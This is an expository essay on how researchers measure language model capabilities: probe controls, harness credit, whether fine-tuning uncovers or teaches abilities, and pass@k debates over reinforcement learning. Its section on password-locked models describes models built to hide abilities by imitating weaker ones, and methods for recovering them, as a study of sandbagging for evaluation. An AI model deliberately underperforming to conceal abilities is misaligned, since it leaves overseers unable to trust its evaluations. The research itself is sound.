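Researchers who study the inside of language models have to separate what the model computes from what their own tools compute. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. A probe may score well because the model represents the property, or because the probe itself has learned it from the training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

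Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on a real task, such as identifying parts of speech, and its accuracy on arbitrary labels. Linear probes and small neural networks identified parts of speech about equally well, but the neural networks did much better on the arbitrary labels. Their success at identifying parts of speech was therefore weaker evidence about the model.

Testers can treat prompts, codebooks and harnesses in the same way. Bhargava and colleagues in effect had a control, since evenly drawn targets are mostly wrong continuations. In Falcon-7B, their search reached the true next token about 51 percentage points more often than it reached such targets, which suggests that the model contributed a good deal to the result. Zhong and Andreas tested memory with 262,144 arbitrary associations. A model of width 128 learned 4.5 percent of them with random inner layers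 and 80.5 percent after full training. Their algorithmic results are therefore unlikely to have come from storing answers, although they used wider models for those. For the universal random networks, the corresponding control would be to train codebooks on 1,857 arbitrary rules and see whether that works just as well.

A control with random labels doesn't detect when the prompt itself supplies a short program, though. A prompt that explains column addition helps with every sum but not with a random table, so it passes the control even if the model knew nothing about addition beforehand. A better control is an invented operation with equally simple instructions. If the model performs it as well as addition, its success at addition probably shows only that it can follow instructions.

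### Missing information and insufficient resources

A model can also fail for reasons that more computation can't fix. In the preprint *LLM Capability Limits* (August 2026), Liu distinguishes a system's structural capability from the part it can realise within a budget. Structural capability depends on which differences between situations reach the system and which actions it can carry out. If two situations look identical to the system but require opposite answers, it will respond to both in the same way. If they are equally common, its average accuracy on them can't exceed 50 percent, however long it reasons.

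In the coin example, a system that sees only the first toss cannot determine whether the two tosses differ. Better prompting helps only if the prompt reveals the second toss. A system that sees both tosses has the information it needs, but it may lack the resources to compare them correctly. Liu gives a case in which the better-informed system is always wrong at a particular budget, while the less-informed one always gives the same answer and is right half the time. An upgrade can therefore raise a system's best attainable score while lowering the score a user currently gets.

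Liu's second quantity, the part that a system can realise within a budget, corresponds closely to the budgeted maximum C. The first is useful for asking whether a model that failed had the information it needed. But the distinction doesn't remove triviality by itself. Liu counts tools among the things that determine what a system can execute, so a system with a calculator has addition in its structural capability. The same search tool can also help a system use its existing capability, by sorting documents already available to it, or change that capability, by finding a new fact.

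### Restrictions that exclude trivial success

The most direct test for help from the harness is to run the same procedure e with a program M₀ that only copies text, and subtract:

gain = S(M, e, T) − S(M₀, e, T).

For the harness that sends "Repeat 57", both scores are 100 percent, so the gain is zero. In the invented programming test, where the model ran and corrected its own programs, a copier would presumably solve nothing, so the model would keep all 64 points. The table compares this test with other restrictions.

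| Restriction | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The harness may do far less computing than the task needs | Harnesses that work out the answers | Excludes tools that real users have; leaves almost no harness for tasks as easy as addition |
| One short prompt must serve all questions | Answers written in one at a time, and long answer tables | Excludes manuals, large sets of examples and prompts suited to particular questions |
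| Subtract the score of a copying program | Credit for the harness's work | Gives too little credit when the model could also have done that work unaided |
| Compare with arbitrary or invented tasks | Credit for the search, or for merely following instructions | Needs more experiments and a judgment about which tasks are equally hard |
| The prompt may not explain how to do the task | Programs for the model to execute | Misses models that needed only a reminder |

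The second and third rows are enough to keep the copying model from counting as able to add, and neither has a major drawback. They also rule out the claim that every failure is a failure of prompting, since a short prompt cannot contain an arbitrarily long program. Under the orthodox view, there are still plenty of procedures to search. An evaluation of a complete product should still report its full score, because a customer doesn't care whether the model or the calculator did the sum.

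Forbidding prompts that explain a method makes sense only for some purposes. A scientist who asks whether training taught a model to add has to keep the method out of the prompt. Someone assessing danger should usually allow it, because an attacker can paste in a published method that he could not carry out alone. If he could carry out every step himself, the model has added little more than speed. No rule will exactly separate explaining a method from reminding a model of it, because someone can expand a hint into full instructions one sentence at a time.

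## Whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it

Fine-tuning, like prompting, can bring out a method the model already has or give it a new one. Testers have more trouble telling which has happened with fine-tuning, because they can't read a change to billions of weights the way they can read a prompt. Suppose a model fails a task however testers word the question, but succeeds after they train it on a hundred examples. Chen and colleagues would probably credit the original model with the ability, whereas Harding and Sharadin would credit a second model that the training produced.

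Whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it matters for safety. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model already has the ability, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If fine-tuning has to teach the ability, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Scores before fine-tuning don't show which case applies, because a model with a dormant ability and a model with none can both score zero.

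### What the two main methods do

In supervised fine-tuning, testers collect questions with good answers, called demonstrations. The training program adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. It often goes through the same examples many times.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, usually several for each question. A checker scores them, for instance by running a program against tests, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Nobody shows the model a right answer, so it can learn only from those it happens to produce.

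Many researchers associate supervised fine-tuning with imitation and reinforcement learning with discovery. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that neither label shows whether a model has gained an ability. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, and R is the reward, the ideal result of such training is

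q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind only reweights answers that the model could already give, but the effect can be dramatic. Let right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, with β = 0.1. The odds of a right answer then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts becomes right 96 percent of the time. One that was right once in a billion attempts still almost always fails.

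Real training does worse than this ideal when right answers are very rare, because the model must produce a right answer before training can reward it. Ten thousand attempts will include about ten right answers if each has a one in a thousand chance of success, but almost certainly none if the chance is one in a billion. Demonstrations avoid this problem by supplying the right answer. Li and Liu conclude that supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or an extensive search, and that reinforcement learning may only amplify abilities the model already had.

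A language model gives nearly every string of text some probability above zero, so in the strict mathematical sense all fine-tuning is reweighting. Li and Liu therefore base the distinction between elicitation and creation on a model's "accessible support", meaning whatever it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent and as creation if it adds to them. Like other definitions with a budget, this one depends on the user's resources, so the same training could be elicitation for a large laboratory and creation for a single user.

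### Password-locked models

Researchers rarely know what an ordinary model could do before fine-tuning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a behaviour seen after reinforcement learning may have been absent from the original model, only improbable, or present in its training data all along. The study trains a small transformer from scratch on elementary steps for rewriting strings, so researchers know its training history and can classify each of its later solutions exactly.

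Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, instead gave existing models an ability that they knew was hidden. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers by fine-tuning without the password. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words but can't include a French dictionary. The password contains no information about the tasks, so the locked models had the abilities by construction.

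The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters on four tasks. A fifth, artificial task used much smaller ones.

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Solve programming problems | Close to full recovery, mostly from very few examples |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from the MATH benchmark, with written steps | Close to full recovery, mostly from very few examples |
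| Code critiques | Explain why a program is wrong | Fast improvement that stopped well short of full recovery |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Close to full recovery, but only after hundreds of examples |
| Function composition | Apply a series of simple rules to four digits | Recovery from a small number of examples |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because a multiple-choice answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The shortfall on critiques probably arose because the demonstrations differed from the critiques the model had learned to give with the password. When the researchers used demonstrations in that original style, the model recovered almost all of its performance.

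The recovery also extended to kinds of problems that were not in the training examples. Training on one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, unlocked the others. In models locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations from one usually unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. Results on MMLU varied with the subject of the demonstrations.

Poor demonstrations were a more serious problem. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often fell far short of their hidden level, no matter how many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations such as one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise for any ability that exceeds what the testers can demonstrate.

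Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but its success depended on how good the locked model's ordinary answers were. In one version, the model answered 640 problems per round for 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it each time on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never answered correctly, so there were few right answers to reward. It failed when the locked model had learned to print random tokens. Reinforcement learning often worked better after brief fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations.

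Two details of the study make it unlikely that the demonstrations taught these abilities afresh. First, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Bad answers are unlikely to have taught the models to give good ones, so the training probably just disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results. Second, Pythia-1B remained poor at coding even though the researchers had trained it to imitate the strong model's answers on a tenth of the problems, which for code is more than 380. But Pythia-1B is a much smaller model, so it may learn more slowly.

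Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities. The researchers trained them specifically to do the tasks well with the password, which may have kept the good behaviour easy to elicit. On the artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. The researchers did not train any of the models to resist fine-tuning.

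### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach

A model can also have a hidden ability that nobody deliberately concealed. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. At many points during training, they tested whether the models could produce small blue circles, a combination that was not in the training pictures. They tried an ordinary prompt, a prompt that exaggerated the colour, and adding or subtracting the components for particular features in the model's internal activity.

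With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The other two methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, and no method worked before then. Adding the "blue" component failed on earlier versions of the same model, so it can't have produced the picture by itself. When Park and colleagues put the prompt-processing module from a finished model into earlier versions, ordinary prompts worked from about the same point as the other methods. The later training seems mainly to have connected the prompts to an ability that the rest of the network already had.

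The researchers found something similar with photographs of celebrities. Ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat, a combination missing from the training data, still failed after 2 million training steps, while the internal intervention began to succeed at around 500,000. These are good examples of an ability without matching performance, but the task only requires combining two familiar features. Park and colleagues caution that their findings come mainly from synthetic data, and the results don't show how often language models have abilities that ordinary prompts fail to elicit.

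### Training a handful of parameters

If an ability is already in a language model, a tiny change to the model's weights might be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this by training small numbers of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. It is hard to see how a large new skill could fit in so little space, so most of the skill must come from the rest of the model.

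Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer parameters. Their method prepares a set of fixed changes to the weights, built partly from the model's own weight matrices, and training sets only the strength of each change. With 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent.

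The size of that gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper, with a baseline taken from earlier work, puts the untrained model at 88.2 percent. That would leave a gain of only about 4 points. Harder tests provide more persuasive evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2 percent. Training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, although the baseline and the full fine-tuning result again come from the earlier work.

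Supervised fine-tuning was much less effective than reinforcement learning at this scale. It reached 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120, compared with 95 percent for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration forces the model to store irrelevant details, such as the style of the answer, along with the useful part. A reward carries less information, but all of it is about success. So the minimum number of parameters depends on the training method as well as on what the model already knows.

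### Criteria for uncovering and their exceptions

The simplest criterion is that an ability was already there if a little data brings it out. This is often reasonable, but it can fail in both directions. It works when an example shows a model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", for which the desired answer could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer is wanted without teaching any arithmetic. But the locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU even though they had the ability. And a single example, repeated often enough, can teach a model an invented person's telephone number, which it can't have known before.

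Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that ignores such memorised facts. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L),

summed over the first pass through the training data. If the losses on four examples are 8, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and L is 1 bit, the model has absorbed 7 + 2 = 9 bits of information that helps with new examples. If the right answers are random, training can't improve predictions for new examples, so the total is about zero however well the model memorises the old ones.

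With this measure, *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance, sometimes only a few bits from one example. The two processes may also progress differently during training. If a new skill has 50 parts and each example covers one at random, a model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then, each example can help more than the one before, because the model has already learned more of the other parts. If the model already has the skill, most of the improvement comes from the first few examples.

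That difference in shape might separate uncovering from teaching fairly clearly, but other things affect it. Learning the required format can produce a burst of early progress that resembles uncovering, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also show that the total changes with the training algorithm. And a new rule can be very small. If a model can already add, testers can teach it an invented operation, a ⊕ b = a + b + 1, with only a few bits of information. The model will then get new problems right, even though nobody had defined the operation before.

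The same example undermines the criterion of few parameters, since a small change to the weights could add the extra 1. A small update shows only that the missing part was small. A large update is weak evidence too, as the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K shows. Morris and colleagues also report that Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama at every level they tested, perhaps because its original training included similar problems. If so, some of what a tiny update brings out may be familiarity with the test.

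Transfer to tasks outside the training data can be stronger evidence that fine-tuning uncovered an ability, although teaching general habits can also produce it. Demonstrations in algebra can't contain the solution to a programming problem, so a locked model that improves at both after training on algebra probably had both abilities already. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports a less clear case. A Qwen model was trained on 363 long tasks that required several tools, and its score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose even though none of the tasks involved software engineering. The model may already have been a capable programmer that lost track of long jobs, or the training may have taught it general habits for long jobs, such as checking its work. The study finds that the trained model verifies its work better and pursues goals more steadily,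 which fits both explanations, and it calls for controlled comparisons to establish the cause.

Researchers can also compare the model's internal mechanisms before and after training. If the same part of the network performs the task both times, training has probably only connected it to the prompt, as in the image generators. But random transformers are an exception, because their inner layers stay the same while training finds an encoding that makes them add. An unchanged mechanism may therefore be one that could have performed almost any task with the right input. The intervention on the image generators is better evidence because it used components for colour and size that the model had already learned.

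The last criterion is that the same training fails on a weaker model. If it does, the demonstrations don't contain everything a model needs, but the stronger model may just learn faster. A Spanish speaker will learn Italian from fewer lessons than someone who speaks only English, but that doesn't mean the Spanish speaker already knew Italian. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach most of their best performance, which could mean that they know more or that they are easier to steer.

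### Comparison with a model that lacks the ability

A better comparison would use a model that matches the original in size, architecture and general training but has never had the chance to learn the ability. Researchers would give both models the same fine-tuning and compare how quickly they improve. They could add a third model with a hidden ability, such as a password-locked one, to show how quickly a model improves when fine-tuning only uncovers an ability. The scores below are invented.

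| Number of demonstrations | Model with a hidden ability | Model without the ability | Model in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 11% | 30% |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 70% | 81% |

After 10,000 demonstrations, all three models do well, so a tester would learn little from the last row alone. The earlier rows show that the model in question starts far ahead of the model without the ability, but that it lacks something the locked model has.

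*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that clearly lacked a skill. In earlier experiments from the same series, researchers trained a model only on error-free mathematical solutions, so it never learned to correct mistakes. A short round of fine-tuning couldn't teach it to, and fine-tuning all the weights worked only if it lasted about as long as the original training. Locked models, by contrast, recovered after one demonstration, though the tasks and models were different. *Bits That Count* comes closer to the ideal comparison, with controlled experiments that link the amount of information needed to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

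The comparison is hard to make for the largest models. Few organisations can afford to train such a model twice, and removing every text that might help with a skill is difficult. If they remove too little, the comparison model picks up part of the skill, but if they remove too much, it may also lose the reading or reasoning it needs to learn from the demonstrations. Earlier versions of the same model are a cheaper substitute and worked well for Park and colleagues, but earlier versions of a language model would lack many abilities besides the one being tested.

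### Abilities that are partly there

Even an ideal comparison would often give an intermediate result like the one in the last column, because a model can have the parts of an ability without the whole. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes whether a model can carry out each step of a task separately before training from whether it ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. In experiments with three small language models on artificial tasks, some versions could do every step reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training in combining the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

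If the steps were independent, a model that got each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time would complete the task about 60 percent of the time. A model with that accuracy that never completes the task must lack something else, such as the ability to choose the next step. These models could do the individual steps from the start. Supervised training taught them to combine the steps, and reinforcement learning made complete solutions common, so neither "uncovering" nor "teaching" describes the whole process.

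*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts such cases on a continuous scale by measuring how long a program must be to get a given level of performance out of a model. The program may include changes to the weights. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, a model with only its original training could perform strongly, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training, a program of less than a kilobyte was enough. On a strict reading, the ability was within reach from the start, and further training only shortened the program needed to use it. But a gigabyte can hold a large library of textbooks, so a model that needs a program that long can hardly be said to have had the whole ability beforehand.

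The difference is therefore one of degree, with clear cases at both ends. A locked model that recovers after one demonstration already had the ability, while a model that has to repeat most of its training did not. These experiments don't support a particular cut-off between them, whether in examples, parameters or bytes. Testers can still report how much training the model needed, where the demonstrations came from and how a comparison model performed. A single label would be unhelpful for OpenAI's biology-trained gpt-oss, because much of its improvement came from no longer refusing and some may have come from new material. For judging danger, how much training a model needs matters more than the label, because an attacker who needs only ten examples can get them whether the examples uncover the ability or teach it.

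## Whether one success in many attempts shows an ability

People who can't fine-tune a model can still ask it the same question many times. If it succeeds once after 99 failures, that seems too little to show an ability under the orthodox definition, which requires reliable success. But drawing 100 answers and keeping one that passes a test is also a procedure, and it may work reliably even when a single attempt rarely does.

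### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is its chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over the problems. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while model B has a 20 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt.

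| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

A leads with three or fewer attempts and B leads with four or more, so the ranking depends on the number of attempts, as it can depend on any other budget.

Testers don't know p, so they draw n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the right ones, c. The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gives this estimator:

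pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no right one. If two answers out of ten are right and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible groups contain only wrong answers, and the estimate is 53 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 20 percent into the first formula gives 49 percent. That shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average, because chance errors in the observed rate do not cancel once the formula raises them to a power.

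The main Codex model solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. Much of that increase came from problems the model rarely gets right. On one printed example, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.005, which gives about a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k, the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied answers, which are more likely to include a right one over many attempts. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour performance at either low or high k.

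### Guesses and checks

A high pass@k can come from guessing. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99 percent of the time. Guessing can also work when there are many more possible answers. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that many AI researchers use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses, the right number comes up about 64 percent of the time. It is much harder to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

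Even when a correct answer is not due to chance, someone has to recognise it among the other attempts. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and picks the best answer. A Codex model with extra training solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval with one attempt. When the researchers drew 100 answers and used the tests to choose, the score was 77.5 percent. When they instead chose the answer whose tokens the model had assigned the highest probability on average, the score was 44.5 percent. The correct programs were among the answers in both cases, but most of the gain from drawing more answers depended on having the tests.

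Taking the most common answer is another way to choose among attempts without a checker. This works if the model is right 20 percent of the time and its wrong answers are all different. If the same wrong answer comes up 40 percent of the time, this method will select it, and more attempts will make that more certain.

Whether rare success is useful depends on how hard each attempt is to check. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a user has to check a thousand on average to find a success. That is practical for someone with a program that checks formal proofs, but not for a chemist who has to synthesise every suggestion. A claim that a model can do something "in 1,000 attempts" is incomplete without a description of who or what identifies the successful one.

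### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, is central to a dispute about reasoning models. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, using a checker that rewards correct final answers, which sharply raises their scores on a single attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

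They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after such training, on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without solved examples, and up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better when given few attempts. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

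The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, one was newly solved after training and four were no longer solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on competition problems. The table gives its scores on 821 problems that they kept out of training.

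| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the base model already contains the trained model's ways of reasoning and limits what the trained model can solve. On this view, training makes right answers more frequent but adds no new ones. To rule out guessing, the researchers read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems.

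The evidence that training failed to raise the limit is stronger than the evidence that it lowered it. Six training algorithms gave pass@256 scores between 67.0 and 69.7 percent on the same 821 problems, compared with 69.1 for the base model, and differences that small could be chance. A clear loss appears only after longer training. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions scored above the base model at every number of attempts they tested, so their measure can detect a higher limit.

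The training method offers an explanation. In the widely used algorithm GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one answer in eight is right, its weight is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, more than 99 percent of its groups of eight contain no right answer.

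*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied, so some of its rare solutions can disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. It proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems and training it normally where right answers are frequent enough. In a diagnostic study of 3,000 prompts, this preserved the rare solutions.

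### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, with c as the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

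Reading thousands of long solutions by hand was impractical, so a small DeepSeek model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended.

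Other benchmarks gave little support. On two easier sets, the base model also soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues suggest this was because Minerva's many physics questions were too different from the training problems.

In their checks of the reasoning, Yue and colleagues found a sound solution by a base model for five of six hard AIME problems, while Wen and colleagues report that their base model often reached right answers through flawed arguments. These findings can both be true, because the first requires only one sound solution per problem, even among many flawed ones. The first check covers very few problems, and the second depends on a fallible judge. If the judge accepts 1 percent of flawed solutions, it has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one out of 100. That error would help the base model, but a bias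 toward the tidier style of a trained model would hurt it.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding right answers encourages sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If α is greater than β, sound solutions receive positive weights on average, even though the checker evaluates only the final answer. However, the proof assumes that each group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, so it does not apply to problems on which every attempt fails. The limit would move only if some of those problems became solvable.

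### Longer training

Another reply is that the experiments ended too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, Mingjie Liu's team at Nvidia suspected that earlier studies had trained models on a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. In its 2025 project, ProRL, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reported that the trained model solved some problems the starting model could not, even with extensive sampling.

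Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested that claim in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave both models up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some puzzles, then sorted the questions by which model had solved them at least once. These are the results for the second version of ProRL.

| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
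| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

After longer training, the model solved some problems it hadn't solved before, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on more than three times as many that it had solved before. Some of these changes are luck. If both versions had a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt, and each made 8,192 attempts, exactly one of them would solve it nearly half the time. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. Another model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

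Counting questions this way also hides the main benefit of the training. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12 to 96 percent. The original and trained models both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts, so by this measure the training did not change which instances the model can solve. But the improvement would be very large for anyone who could not run 2,048 attempts and check the answers.

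*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model concentrates on solutions it was already likely to produce, which narrows the range of problems it can solve. In the second, prolonged training encourages exploration, which widens that range. Wu and colleagues found the opposite order on two benchmarks, where the model solved more problems partway through training but fewer at the end than at the start. The two-stage pattern may therefore hold for some training methods, but it isn't a general rule.

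### Experiments that make new methods visible

New solutions are easier to identify in the string-rewriting experiments of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, because the researchers know the model's whole training history. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers made problems harder by making the step-by-step solution too long to fit in 256 tokens.

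On the 32 hardest test problems, the original model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. The shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of training. Training the model on its successful answers, without comparing them with failed ones, helped sooner, but the improvement levelled off, partly because the model also copied invalid steps that happened to occur in successful answers.

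The study repeats the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts. It also applied a kind of shortcut it had never needed in training, correctly in seven of nine cases.

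This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can assemble a method the model almost never used before. But which problems count as unsolvable here depends on the token limit. With a higher limit, the original models might have solved the longer problems one step at a time, in which case training only gave them a shorter way to reach answers they could already reach.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that had not finished their original training. On GSM8K, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but when supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made existing successes more frequent. However, 32 attempts is far fewer than the hundreds at which some of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed.

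*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from whether final answers are right may need exponentially many checks to improve much on the base model. Real problems may be much easier than the worst case, particularly when the model can already do each step separately.

### What remains in dispute

Qu argues that the effect of training depends on what the model could do beforehand. If the model already produces complete solutions, training should raise pass@k mostly at small k. If it can do every step but rarely combines them, successful training should also raise pass@k at large k. This would explain why the string-rewriting model gained new solutions while many mathematics models did not. But Qu's experiments were small and artificial, and a large language model's skills are hard to divide into steps.

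Researchers also disagree about when a solution counts as new. Like Li and Liu, Wu and colleagues set a practical limit. They call a question accessible if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a chosen threshold. If a model's chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, it has gained access to the question under a threshold of 1 in 100, but it already had access under a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

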